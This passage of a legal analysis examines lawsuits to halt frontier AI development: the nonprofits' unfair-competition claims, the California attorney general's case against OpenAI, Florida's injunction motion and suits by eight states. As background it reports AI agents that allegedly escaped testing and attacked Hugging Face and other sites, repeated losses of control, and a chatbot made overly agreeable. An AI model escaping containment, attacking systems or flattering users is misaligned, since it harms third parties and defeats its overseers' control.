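Suing under the UCL may avoid this rule, because the UCL has its own standing requirement, the loss of money or property. The nonprofits can rely on the cigarette case, in which the plaintiff based its UCL claim on a law it could not have enforced directly. But the California Supreme Court has also held that a plaintiff may not use the UCL to get around a law that actually bars the lawsuit. The statute in the cigarette case did not mention private lawsuits, whereas the phrase "but not otherwise" seems to be such a bar.

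Section 3493 probably limits nuisance lawsuits and not claims under the UCL, which the legislature wrote to cover violations of almost any law. Still, the companies have a reasonable argument, and the California Supreme Court does not appear to have settled the question. If the companies won on this point, the nonprofits would need to show a special injury, base their UCL claim on a different law, or rely on the UCL's ban on unfair practices.

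### Practices that are unfair but not illegal

A practice can violate the UCL because it is unfair, even if no other law prohibits it. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined unfairness between competitors by reference to antitrust law, and it left open the test for other cases. Appeal courts have since used three tests:

- whether the harm to the victims outweighs the usefulness of the practice
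- whether the practice violates a public policy found in a specific constitutional provision, statute or regulation
- whether the practice causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh

In *Nationwide Biweekly v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court noted the disagreement without resolving it.

The test that weighs harm against usefulness suits the nonprofits best because it is so open-ended, but a judge would find it hard to apply without evidence. The test that requires a specific policy is stricter, and although the hacking laws contain a clear policy against breaking into computers, one against building AGI is much harder to find. The test of whether people can avoid the injury has some appeal for the nonprofits, since someone who never uses AI cannot avoid an agent that attacks a hospital. But courts normally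 apply that test to consumers, and the nonprofits are not suing over anything they bought.

The nonprofits also argue that competition pushes companies towards more capable AI, according to EconoTimes. This may explain why each company takes risks it would rather avoid, but the UCL exists to protect competition. A judge is unlikely to call competition unfair without a finding that the companies are competing through dangerous practices.

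### SB 53 and the safe harbour

The companies could argue that California has already decided how to regulate them through SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whereas the nonprofits define frontier systems as those at the leading edge of capability. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. No provision requires a developer to stop development at any level of capability.

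*Cel-Tech* provides the test for this defence too. Los Angeles Cellular had sold mobile phones below cost to attract customers to its phone service, and other phone sellers sued under the UCL. The California Supreme Court recognized a "safe harbour" for conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted, or for situations in which it has barred anyone from suing. Conduct is not permitted just because no statute prohibits it, so the company's pricing did not qualify for the safe harbour merely by not violating a separate statute on below-cost sales.

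Under that test, SB 53 probably does not protect the companies. The legislature required developers to disclose and manage catastrophic risks, but did not declare it lawful to impose those risks on the public. A clause in SB 53 also makes its duties additional to those under other laws.

A more promising version of the argument relies on the law's history. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing the largest models if they posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California then adopted SB 53, which relies mainly on transparency. The companies could argue that the nonprofits want a judge to impose stricter limits than those the governor rejected. This argument does not meet the *Cel-Tech* test, since a veto does not make any conduct lawful and the legislature had passed the stricter bill. It could still influence a judge who is deciding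 whether frontier development is unfair, or whether nuisance law should extend to it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence offers even less protection. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed it on 29 September, and that it calls for companies to commission outside safety checks and track risks as they train and release models. The accord has no mandatory timetable or penalties. Compliance may be evidence of reasonable care, but a voluntary promise cannot make a practice lawful.

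SB 53 could even help the nonprofits. Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). If that document contained the safety framework that SB 53 required OpenAI to publish, the failure may have violated SB 53, and a UCL plaintiff could try to base a claim on that violation. OpenAI would object that only the attorney general may collect penalties under SB 53, but the nonprofits could reply that they are not asking for penalties.

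### Models and their outputs as speech

The companies could also invoke the First Amendment, which protects computer code and video games in some circumstances. No defendant has raised this defence in the nonprofits' case, but another AI company has tried it elsewhere. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Character Technologies and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used Character Technologies' chatbots. The chatbot company argued that the chatbots' output was protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this at that early stage, but allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. The case later settled, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

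In the same month, a Georgia judge treated chatbot output more like ordinary speech. The radio host Mark Walters had sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters could not show the fault that the Constitution requires for defamation. Neither trial court's decision binds a judge in San Francisco.

The nonprofits' case differs from both because it is not about what a chatbot told anyone, and an agent that breaks into a database is not expressing an opinion. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials used a nuisance law to close a bookshop where prostitution was occurring. The Supreme Court found no First Amendment problem, because the law targeted the prostitution and not the books. By the same reasoning, a judge could restrict dangerous testing even though the company also produces speech.

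The First Amendment argument is stronger against the full freeze, which would also stop companies from developing models that write, translate and answer questions better. A ban on improved printing presses would raise a free speech problem even if it applied regardless of what was printed. Under *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), an injunction that restricts speech without regard to its content may burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest. Preventing cyberattacks is such an interest, but a freeze would be difficult to justify if secure testing could prevent the same attacks.

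A company can also raise free speech early in state court under California's anti-SLAPP statute, which lets defendants quickly defeat lawsuits that target speech on public issues. (SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation".) The company would ordinarily have to file its motion within 60 days of service. It would have to show that the claim arises from protected speech, and the nonprofits would then have to show that the claim has at least minimal merit. Filing the motion pauses discovery. If the company loses the motion, it can usually appeal immediately, which pauses the case in the trial court.

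The motion would probably fail at the first step. In *Park v. Board of Trustees* (2017), a university lecturer sued over the denial of tenure, and the university argued that its decision involved protected discussions. The California Supreme Court held that a claim arises from speech only if the speech is itself the alleged wrong, not merely evidence of it. The wrong the nonprofits allege is building and running the systems, and they quote executives to prove what the companies knew.

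They also have a second defence. The anti-SLAPP statute does not apply to a lawsuit that someone brings solely in the public interest, if three conditions are met:

- The plaintiffs want nothing for themselves beyond what the public would receive.
- The case would enforce an important public right and bring a significant public benefit.
- Private enforcement is necessary and costs the plaintiffs far more than their own stake in the case.

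The nonprofits want only an order that would apply for everyone's benefit, so they fit these conditions well. If a judge denied the motion on this ground, the company would also lose its right to an immediate appeal. The statute has an exception for lawsuits over literary, artistic and similar works, but a language model doesn't fit well in a category that includes films and magazine articles.

### The attorney general's case against OpenAI

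Bonta accuses OpenAI of endangering and misleading the public. He calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. He also alleges that OpenAI told the public its tests were strictly controlled and withheld details of other incidents from his investigators. According to Xinhua, he alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 cases in which it lost control.

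Bonta's filing also alleges, according to Headwaters Wire, that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and that the pause ended on 1 October. A company spokesperson had cited the pause in response to Florida's request for a court order. A six-day pause is little evidence of whether a leading developer could afford to stop for long.

| | The nonprofits' case | The attorney general's case |
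|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Five developers | OpenAI only |
| Main objection | Developing more capable AI | Testing AI without adequate safeguards |
| Order sought | No more capable systems, and no autonomous AI research | An end to the unlawful practices and the nuisance |
| Money sought | None | Penalties, restitution and profits |
| Loss of money or property | Required | Not required |
| Special injury | Disputed | Not required |
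| Anti-SLAPP motion | Possible | Not available |

Bonta's public office gives him most of these advantages. He could also subpoena OpenAI before he sued. He says the company sent little in response beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages, though it admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. The nonprofits will get no internal documents from OpenAI before discovery unless the company volunteers them or another case makes them public.

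The UCL allows Bonta to seek up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends heavily on what counts as one violation. If a judge counted 80 losses of control against both OpenAI entities, the maximum would be $400,000. Headwaters Wire reports that the agents took roughly 17,600 attacker actions against Hugging Face, and counting each of those would raise the maximum to $88 million. An order controlling how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than either amount.

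*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that Bonta had apparently singled out OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI labs have recognized. This may be a good answer to Bonta, but it helps the nonprofits, who need to show that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. Bonta's theory makes their case harder, because he attributes the attack to a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety. If he is right, a more careful company might have prevented the attack, and the other four developers can argue that it is not evidence against them. His theory would also suggest that the remedy is better safeguards rather than an end to development.

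For these reasons, Bonta's claims are more likely to survive a demurrer than the nonprofits' broader ones. A ruling in his favour would help the nonprofits' hacking allegation against OpenAI but would add little support to their claim that AGI research is unlawful. If Bonta served OpenAI on the day he sued, its response would be due on 16 December, unless OpenAI obtained an extension or moved the case to federal court.

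## Whether a judge may order a freeze

No public report up to early December describes the nonprofits asking for a preliminary injunction or for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that a judge can issue within a day or two and that usually lasts two or three weeks, until a fuller hearing. The companies have therefore had no such request to oppose, and no judge is known to have considered a freeze in this case.

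California law gives a judge the power to order a freeze. Section 17203 of the Business and Professions Code lets a court make whatever orders "may be necessary to prevent" unfair competition, and it sets no limit on how much of a business an order can affect. But any order is at the judge's discretion, even after a plaintiff wins at trial. Hetzscholdt calls the case for this injunction "considerably more difficult" than the case that advanced AI has safety problems.

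### California's test for an order before trial

A California judge weighs the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial together with how the harm to the plaintiff without an order compares with the harm to the defendant under one. Only harm before the trial counts. The California Supreme Court set out this test in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), in which a county wanted to stop a company from accepting hazardous waste that the county believed the company's permit did not cover.

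Under the same decision, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant if a government shows that it will probably prove a violation of a law that expressly provides for injunctions. The defendant can overcome the presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. The nonprofits are private plaintiffs, so they would not get this presumption and would have to prove that the balance of harm favors them.

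*Butt v. State of California* (1992) explains how a judge combines the two factors. A school district near San Francisco had run out of money and planned to end the school year six weeks early. Parents sued, and the California Supreme Court upheld an order making the state keep the schools open. The court said that the more a plaintiff shows on one factor, the less they must show on the other. But the plaintiff must have some possibility of winning, however serious the harm.

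Richard Posner, a federal appeal judge in Chicago, expressed a similar idea as a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A judge should grant the injunction if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. With a 50 per cent chance of winning, the nonprofits would need only to show more harm than the companies. With a 10 per cent chance, they would need to show more than nine times as much.

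California judges do not calculate this way, but the formula shows why extinction is so useful to the nonprofits' argument. If Hp is the end of humanity, even a tiny P is enough to justify a freeze. Judges avoid that result mainly by counting only harm that the evidence shows is likely to occur before trial.

### The stricter federal test

If a company moved the case to federal court and it stayed there, the nonprofits would have to satisfy *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). An environmental group had won limits on the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because the noise could injure whales. The Supreme Court removed the limits that the Navy had challenged. It held that a plaintiff must show all of the following:

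- It is likely to win.
- It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without an order.
- The balance of hardships favours it.
- An injunction is in the public interest.

The lower courts had accepted a possibility of irreparable harm, and the Supreme Court said that was not enough. A plaintiff who showed only a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe before trial would therefore fail, however many people the catastrophe would kill. The Ninth Circuit still lets a plaintiff get an injunction by raising "serious questions" about the merits instead of showing that it will probably win, but only if the hardships tip sharply in the plaintiff's favour and it meets the other two requirements. The companies could also use the Supreme Court's reasoning about the Navy's need for realistic training, since most of them have sold AI to the Defense Department.

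### Harm between now and a trial

The nonprofits would have to rely on harm to the public, because their own loss of staff time would not justify stopping anyone's research. A judge should be willing to consider that harm because the nonprofits are asking for a public injunction.

The plaintiffs' best evidence would be incidents likely to happen again within months. Florida has already collected many of them for its case against OpenAI. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the state cites the break-in at Hugging Face, attempts to hack US government websites, and an attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. The state also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Many of these were probably trivial, but their number would make it hard for either company to call the July break-in a unique accident.

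Evidence about extinction is harder to use at this stage. Dario Amodei's 25 per cent estimate doesn't specify a period. Spread evenly over 25 years, it would be one percentage point for the year before a trial. A 1 per cent chance of something terrible is still an enormous risk by ordinary standards, and the nonprofits could add that the decisive step, such as training a model that nobody can control, might come long before the harm. But they would need an expert to explain why that step is likely to happen in 2027 rather than 2035.

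The plaintiffs' timing is also a problem. They sued four months after the July incident and have apparently not sought urgent relief since. Judges tend to treat delay as a sign that the plaintiff can wait for trial.

The companies have not yet had to submit evidence. Their obvious first argument is financial harm. A developer that could not improve its models for a year would lose customers to any competitor that could, and Anthropic, on one commentator's reading, told investors that it would fall behind its rivals without self-improving AI. The nonprofits could answer that existing products would stay on sale, and that OpenAI chose to pause its most advanced training, though only for six days.

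The companies could also argue that a freeze would harm people outside the case, including patients waiting for new drugs and security teams that use AI to find software flaws before attackers do. *Loma Portal Civic Club v. American Airlines* (1964) supports this kind of argument. Homeowners near San Diego's airport wanted an injunction against low-flying jets, and the California Supreme Court refused it because of the public interest in air travel. But the airlines were following federal safety rules for those flights, and no comparable rules specify when an AI model is safe enough to train.

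On this evidence, the balance of harm would probably favour the companies if the judge had to choose between a complete freeze and no order. It could favour the nonprofits if they asked only for an end to the most dangerous tests.

### After a trial

To get a permanent injunction, the nonprofits must prove their claim, not just show that they will probably win. The judge would then decide whether an order is justified. Courts do not always stop an activity they find unlawful. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court agreed that dust and vibration from a cement plant were a nuisance to its neighbours, but it refused to close the plant and let the company pay them instead. The plant had cost more than $45 million, and the damage to the neighbours' property was $185,000.

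A judge in San Francisco could not award damages instead of a freeze, because private plaintiffs cannot recover damages under the UCL. The judge could still order something less than a freeze, such as better isolation for experiments.

### Defining what the companies may not do

A company must be able to tell from an injunction what it has to stop doing. In the San Jose gang case, *Acuna*, the defendants argued that words such as "annoy" and "harass" were too vague. The California Supreme Court disagreed because the rest of the order made their meaning clear enough for an ordinary person. The words "more capable" would be harder to clarify through context, because even specialists disagree about how to measure an AI system's capability.

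A judge could use a substitute that is easier to measure, but each has a weakness:

- **Computing power.** The judge could ban training runs above a set size, such as the 10^26 operations in SB 53. A company's records would show whether it had obeyed, but better methods can produce a stronger model with less computing.
- **Test scores.** The judge could ban any system that beats the company's November scores on a list of tests. A company could then improve its system at everything that the tests do not measure.
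- **All further training.** This is the clearest rule, but it would also stop companies from retraining a model to fix a dangerous flaw.

The difference between a new model and an update is equally unclear. Suppose a company retrains a model to stop it from leaking passwords, and its score on a programming test happens to rise from 70 to 72 per cent. The company would call this a repair, but the nonprofits could call the result a more capable system. A developer can also improve a model's performance without retraining it, by giving it better tools or more time on each problem. According to EconoTimes, the nonprofits' request covers "AI systems", not just models, so adding new tools to an old model might violate an order granted on those terms.

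Someone would also have to check that the companies were obeying the freeze. The judge could appoint an expert to inspect training records, with limits on who else could see them, and require executives to swear that their companies had complied. SB 53 protects some employees of AI companies who report serious dangers to the authorities, which might help expose violations. But an inspector who visited once a month could miss much of the work done by AI agents that run day and night.

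The penalties for violating an injunction are small. A California judge can fine a party up to $1,000 for each act of contempt and jail a person for up to five days. A separate section of the UCL allows public prosecutors, but not the nonprofits, to seek up to $6,000 for each intentional violation. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a company that ignored the freeze for a year might owe about $2.2 million. Few executives would risk jail or public disgrace by openly defying a judge. They are more likely to interpret an unclear order in their own favor, which would be hard to punish because contempt requires a clear order and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

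The UCL may also not apply to training outside California. An injunction binds a company wherever it operates, but in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011) the California Supreme Court held that the UCL did not cover nonresident employees' unpaid overtime for work in other states. SpaceX's AI business built its main data centres around Memphis, Tennessee, and could argue that training there falls outside the UCL. The nonprofits would reply that agents attacking computers in California cause harm in California, even if the developer trained them in Tennessee.

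A freeze would apply only to the developers the nonprofits sued, leaving others at home and abroad free to continue. Judges regularly stop one polluter while others carry on, because the people downstream still get cleaner water. With AI, the benefit may be much smaller if a rival not covered by the freeze soon builds the same model with weaker safeguards. The nonprofits' best reply is that they have sued leading developers, so the others would need time to catch up.

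### The plaintiffs' bond

Section 529 of the California Code of Civil Procedure requires a plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction to post a bond to compensate the defendant if the plaintiff turns out not to have been entitled to the injunction. The judge sets the amount by estimating what the order could cost the defendant. In *ABBA Rubber v. Seaquist* (1991), an appeal court reversed an order barring a competitor from soliciting a rubber company's customers, partly because it found the $1,000 bond too low.

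A realistic estimate of the bond for a freeze on five developers would be billions of dollars. If a bond company charged 1 per cent a year, a $1 billion bond would cost the nonprofits $10 million a year, and the bond company would probably also demand assets as security. Courts can excuse plaintiffs too poor to provide a bond, but established organizations with paid staff would have difficulty qualifying.

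The bond requirement may be one reason the nonprofits have not asked for an order before trial. It does not apply to permanent injunctions, or to California's attorney general at any stage. Federal judges have more freedom and often require only a token bond from public interest groups, so on this point the nonprofits might be better off in federal court.

### A narrow order and a broad one

The following two orders are illustrations, not quotations from any filing.

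*Narrow:* Until trial, OpenAI may not test the hacking abilities of an AI agent on any computer that can reach the internet.

The broad freeze bars each of the five developers, until trial, from training, releasing or internally using any AI system more capable than its own best system on 12 November 2026.

| | Narrow order | Broad order |
|---|---|---|
| Link to past harm | Close, because OpenAI's agents escaped from such a test in July | Weak for Google, Meta and SpaceXSI |
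| Cost to the companies | The price of isolated computers, and some delay | Possibly billions of dollars |
| Proof of a violation | A network connection | A dispute between experts |
| Likely bond | Modest | Far beyond the nonprofits' means |

A judge could plausibly grant the narrow order if the nonprofits had evidence that OpenAI still ran such tests on poorly isolated machines. OpenAI might also agree to the order. If OpenAI had already moved the tests to better isolated machines, the judge might find no need for an order, because an injunction is meant to prevent future harm, not to punish past conduct.

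But the narrow order would not address most of the nonprofits' concerns. It would not have prevented the false report to the Philadelphia police, and it would allow OpenAI to keep building more powerful models. The broad order would address the risk the nonprofits care about most, but a judge is very unlikely to grant it before trial.

### Leaving policy to lawmakers and agencies

Even if an order were clear and affordable, the companies could argue that a judge should not be the one to issue it, though none has done so in this case. Under a practice called judicial abstention, California courts sometimes decline to decide UCL claims that would require them to do a regulator's work or set complicated economic policy.

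In *California Grocers Association v. Bank of America* (1994), the bank charged customers $3 when a cheque they had deposited bounced. A trial judge found this unfair and ordered the bank to reduce the fee to $1.73. The appeal court reversed the order, reasoning that lawmakers or banking regulators should decide whether to control such fees. The AI companies could argue that if a judge should not set one fee at one bank, a judge should certainly not limit the capability of the country's leading AI systems.

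In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), nursing home residents asked for an order enforcing a state minimum for hours of nursing care. The appeals court left the matter to the state health department, because a judge would have had to work out which rules applied to each home and then check its staffing. Supervising the training of AI models could be even more technical.

The nonprofits would answer that no agency is doing this job. The health department in *Alvarado* licensed and inspected nursing homes, but no American agency approves frontier models before training, and neither SB 53 nor the White House accord fills that gap. ABC News reports that President Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves and that Congress has not regulated them. The complaint argues, in a passage quoted by Claims Journal, that no industry has "the right to self-regulate the development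 of such dangerous products".

*Klein v. Chevron* (2012) supports this reply. Drivers complained that they got less fuel for their money in hot weather because petrol expands. The trial judge abstained, but an appeal court held that the consumer claims could proceed. Courts are more reluctant to abstain if plaintiffs have nowhere else to take their complaint.

However, a judge might agree that nobody is supervising the companies and still believe that lawmakers should decide whether AI development stops. The California Supreme Court recognized a similar limit on judges' power in *Butt*, where it upheld the order to keep the schools open but not the part that let the state pay for it with money the legislature had set aside for other purposes.

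Abstention is therefore a strong argument against the freeze but a weak one against a ban on careless hacking tests. Judges regularly decide whether someone broke into a computer and order people to stop, but they have no accepted legal standard for deciding how intelligent a machine should be.

### The order against Uber and Lyft

A San Francisco judge has already ordered two technology companies to change their business model before trial. *People v. Uber* (2020) concerned drivers whom Uber and Lyft treated as independent contractors. A state law known as AB 5, in force since 1 January 2020, required companies to treat workers as employees unless three conditions were met. One condition was that the worker's job was outside the company's usual business.

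California's attorney general and the city attorneys of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco sued Uber and Lyft on 5 May 2020 under AB 5 and the UCL. They asked for a preliminary injunction in late June, and Judge Ethan Schulman granted it on 10 August, barring the companies from classifying their drivers as contractors. He found it overwhelmingly likely that the state would win because driving passengers was plainly part of the usual business of a company that sells rides, although Uber and Lyft had described themselves as technology platforms rather than transport companies.

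The companies said they could not restructure quickly and many drivers would lose work. Schulman accepted that his order would have far-reaching effects, but he blamed the companies for making those effects worse by refusing for so long to follow the law. He gave them ten days to appeal. Both companies prepared to stop offering rides in California.

On 20 August, hours before the shutdown, the appeal court put the order on hold, on the condition that each chief executive swear that the company had a plan to comply soon after a loss in court. The court upheld the injunction on 22 October, giving little weight to the cost of obeying the law.

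It never took effect. On 3 November, about 59 per cent of California voters approved Proposition 22, a ballot measure that let app-based companies keep treating drivers as contractors if the companies provided some benefits. Uber, Lyft and other companies had spent more than $200 million on the campaign. The California Supreme Court upheld the measure in 2024.

This precedent shows that a San Francisco judge can act quickly against powerful companies. The state won an injunction 97 days after filing its complaint. At that pace, the nonprofits would get a ruling in mid-February 2027 if they filed their motion in early January. The precedent also shows that a company cannot defeat an injunction just by saying that its business depends on the challenged practice.

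The case against Uber and Lyft had a much stronger legal basis than the nonprofits' case. Lawmakers had already decided that companies must classify such workers as employees, and AB 5 expressly let public prosecutors seek injunctions. Schulman applied that rule to the facts. No lawmaker has set a maximum capability for AI, so a judge in the nonprofits' case would have to derive a limit from general terms such as "unfair" and "nuisance". The plaintiffs against Uber and Lyft were also public officials, who did not have to post a bond and could rely on the presumption about public harm.

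An AI company that lost in court might, like Uber, ask voters to change the law. Under current rules, Californians normally vote on citizens' initiatives at November general elections, and the next one is in 2028. The legislature could act sooner. Voters might be less sympathetic than they were to Uber, because a freeze would leave today's chatbots on the market, whereas Uber's customers feared losing a service they used every week.

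### Orders to stop and orders to act

Either side can appeal immediately if a California judge grants or refuses a preliminary injunction. During the appeal, an order to stop doing something normally remains in force, while an order to take action is automatically on hold.

This is because a company that obeys an order to demolish a building cannot get the building back by winning its appeal, while an order not to build only keeps the land as it is. In *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors* (2021), a judge had ordered a county board to remove a member it had appointed unlawfully and seat someone chosen by the governor. The California Supreme Court held that this was an order to act, so the appointed member could stay in office during the appeal.

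A ban on training more capable models looks like an order to stop, and would probably apply from the first day. The companies could object that a freeze changes their normal state, which is constant development. The *Daly* decision leaves little room for this argument, since an order to stop repeated conduct does not become an order to act just because the defendant claims a right to continue. But if the judge also ordered a company to withdraw a model it had released since 12 November, that part of the order would probably be on hold.

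The wording of an order can therefore matter as much as its content. "Install independent monitors" is an order to act, and an appeal could suspend it for a year or more. "Do not run hacking tests without independent monitors" would require nearly the same thing but is more likely to take effect immediately. The companies could ask the appeal court for a stay in either case, as Uber and Lyft did. In federal court, an appeal does not automatically suspend an order of either kind, and a defendant has to persuade a judge to grant a stay.

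### Florida's motion and the eight states

Florida's case against OpenAI is further along than the nonprofits'. Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reported its return to state court on 14 September. Two weeks later the state moved for a temporary injunction, Florida's term for a court order that applies before trial. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the injunction would apply to Sam Altman personally as well as to the company.

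The motion covers far more than frontier development. According to Stan, Florida wants the court to:

- stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails
- bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT
- stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
- stop it from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and accuracy
- limit human-like features, such as the chatbot's use of the first person, and techniques that prolong conversations

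Most of these requests follow from the original lawsuit. *Florida sues OpenAI, citing FSU shooting* (Rohrer, 2026) traces that lawsuit to claims that ChatGPT helped people commit acts of violence. The request about new models goes much further, and the judge could reject it while granting some of the others.

Florida argues that OpenAI has no reason to resist because its leaders have publicly supported slower development. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," Florida writes in its motion, referring to Odysseus, who had his crew bind him so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The legal argument is incomplete because Altman supported rules for the whole industry and did not agree to an order against OpenAI alone. The leaders' statements are more useful to Florida on the balance of harm, because OpenAI would have trouble describing any slowdown as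 a disaster.

Claims Journal found from court records that the motion was still pending in mid-November, more than six weeks after Florida filed it. No later report describes a hearing or a decision. If the judge denies the motion, the state can still pursue the damages claim that the Florida Attorney General's Office announced in June. A Florida judge can also let the state, as a public plaintiff, proceed without a bond.

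The eight states each sued in their own courts on 14 October. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main complaint is that OpenAI made ChatGPT too agreeable and had it simulate compassion to win users' trust, which meant it could reinforce delusions or give dangerous medical advice. The headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) shows that they also object to autonomous hacking.

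Reports differ on how many of the states want to restrict self-improving models. Claims Journal attributes the request to the lawsuits as a group, while Xinhua says only that "some of the legal demands" include it. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded by citing parental controls, reminders to take breaks and protections for younger users, none of which concerns self-improvement. No report describes a ruling in any of the eight cases, or a motion like Florida's for an order before trial.

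Florida and the eight states have asked for conditional limits, which are easier to defend than the nonprofits' fixed ceiling. OpenAI could continue if it accepted independent guardrails or showed that its self-improving models were aligned with human values. The second condition may be close to a ban in practice, because researchers have no agreed test for alignment. A judge who adopted it would have to decide what proof is enough, which is much the same problem as defining a cap on capability.
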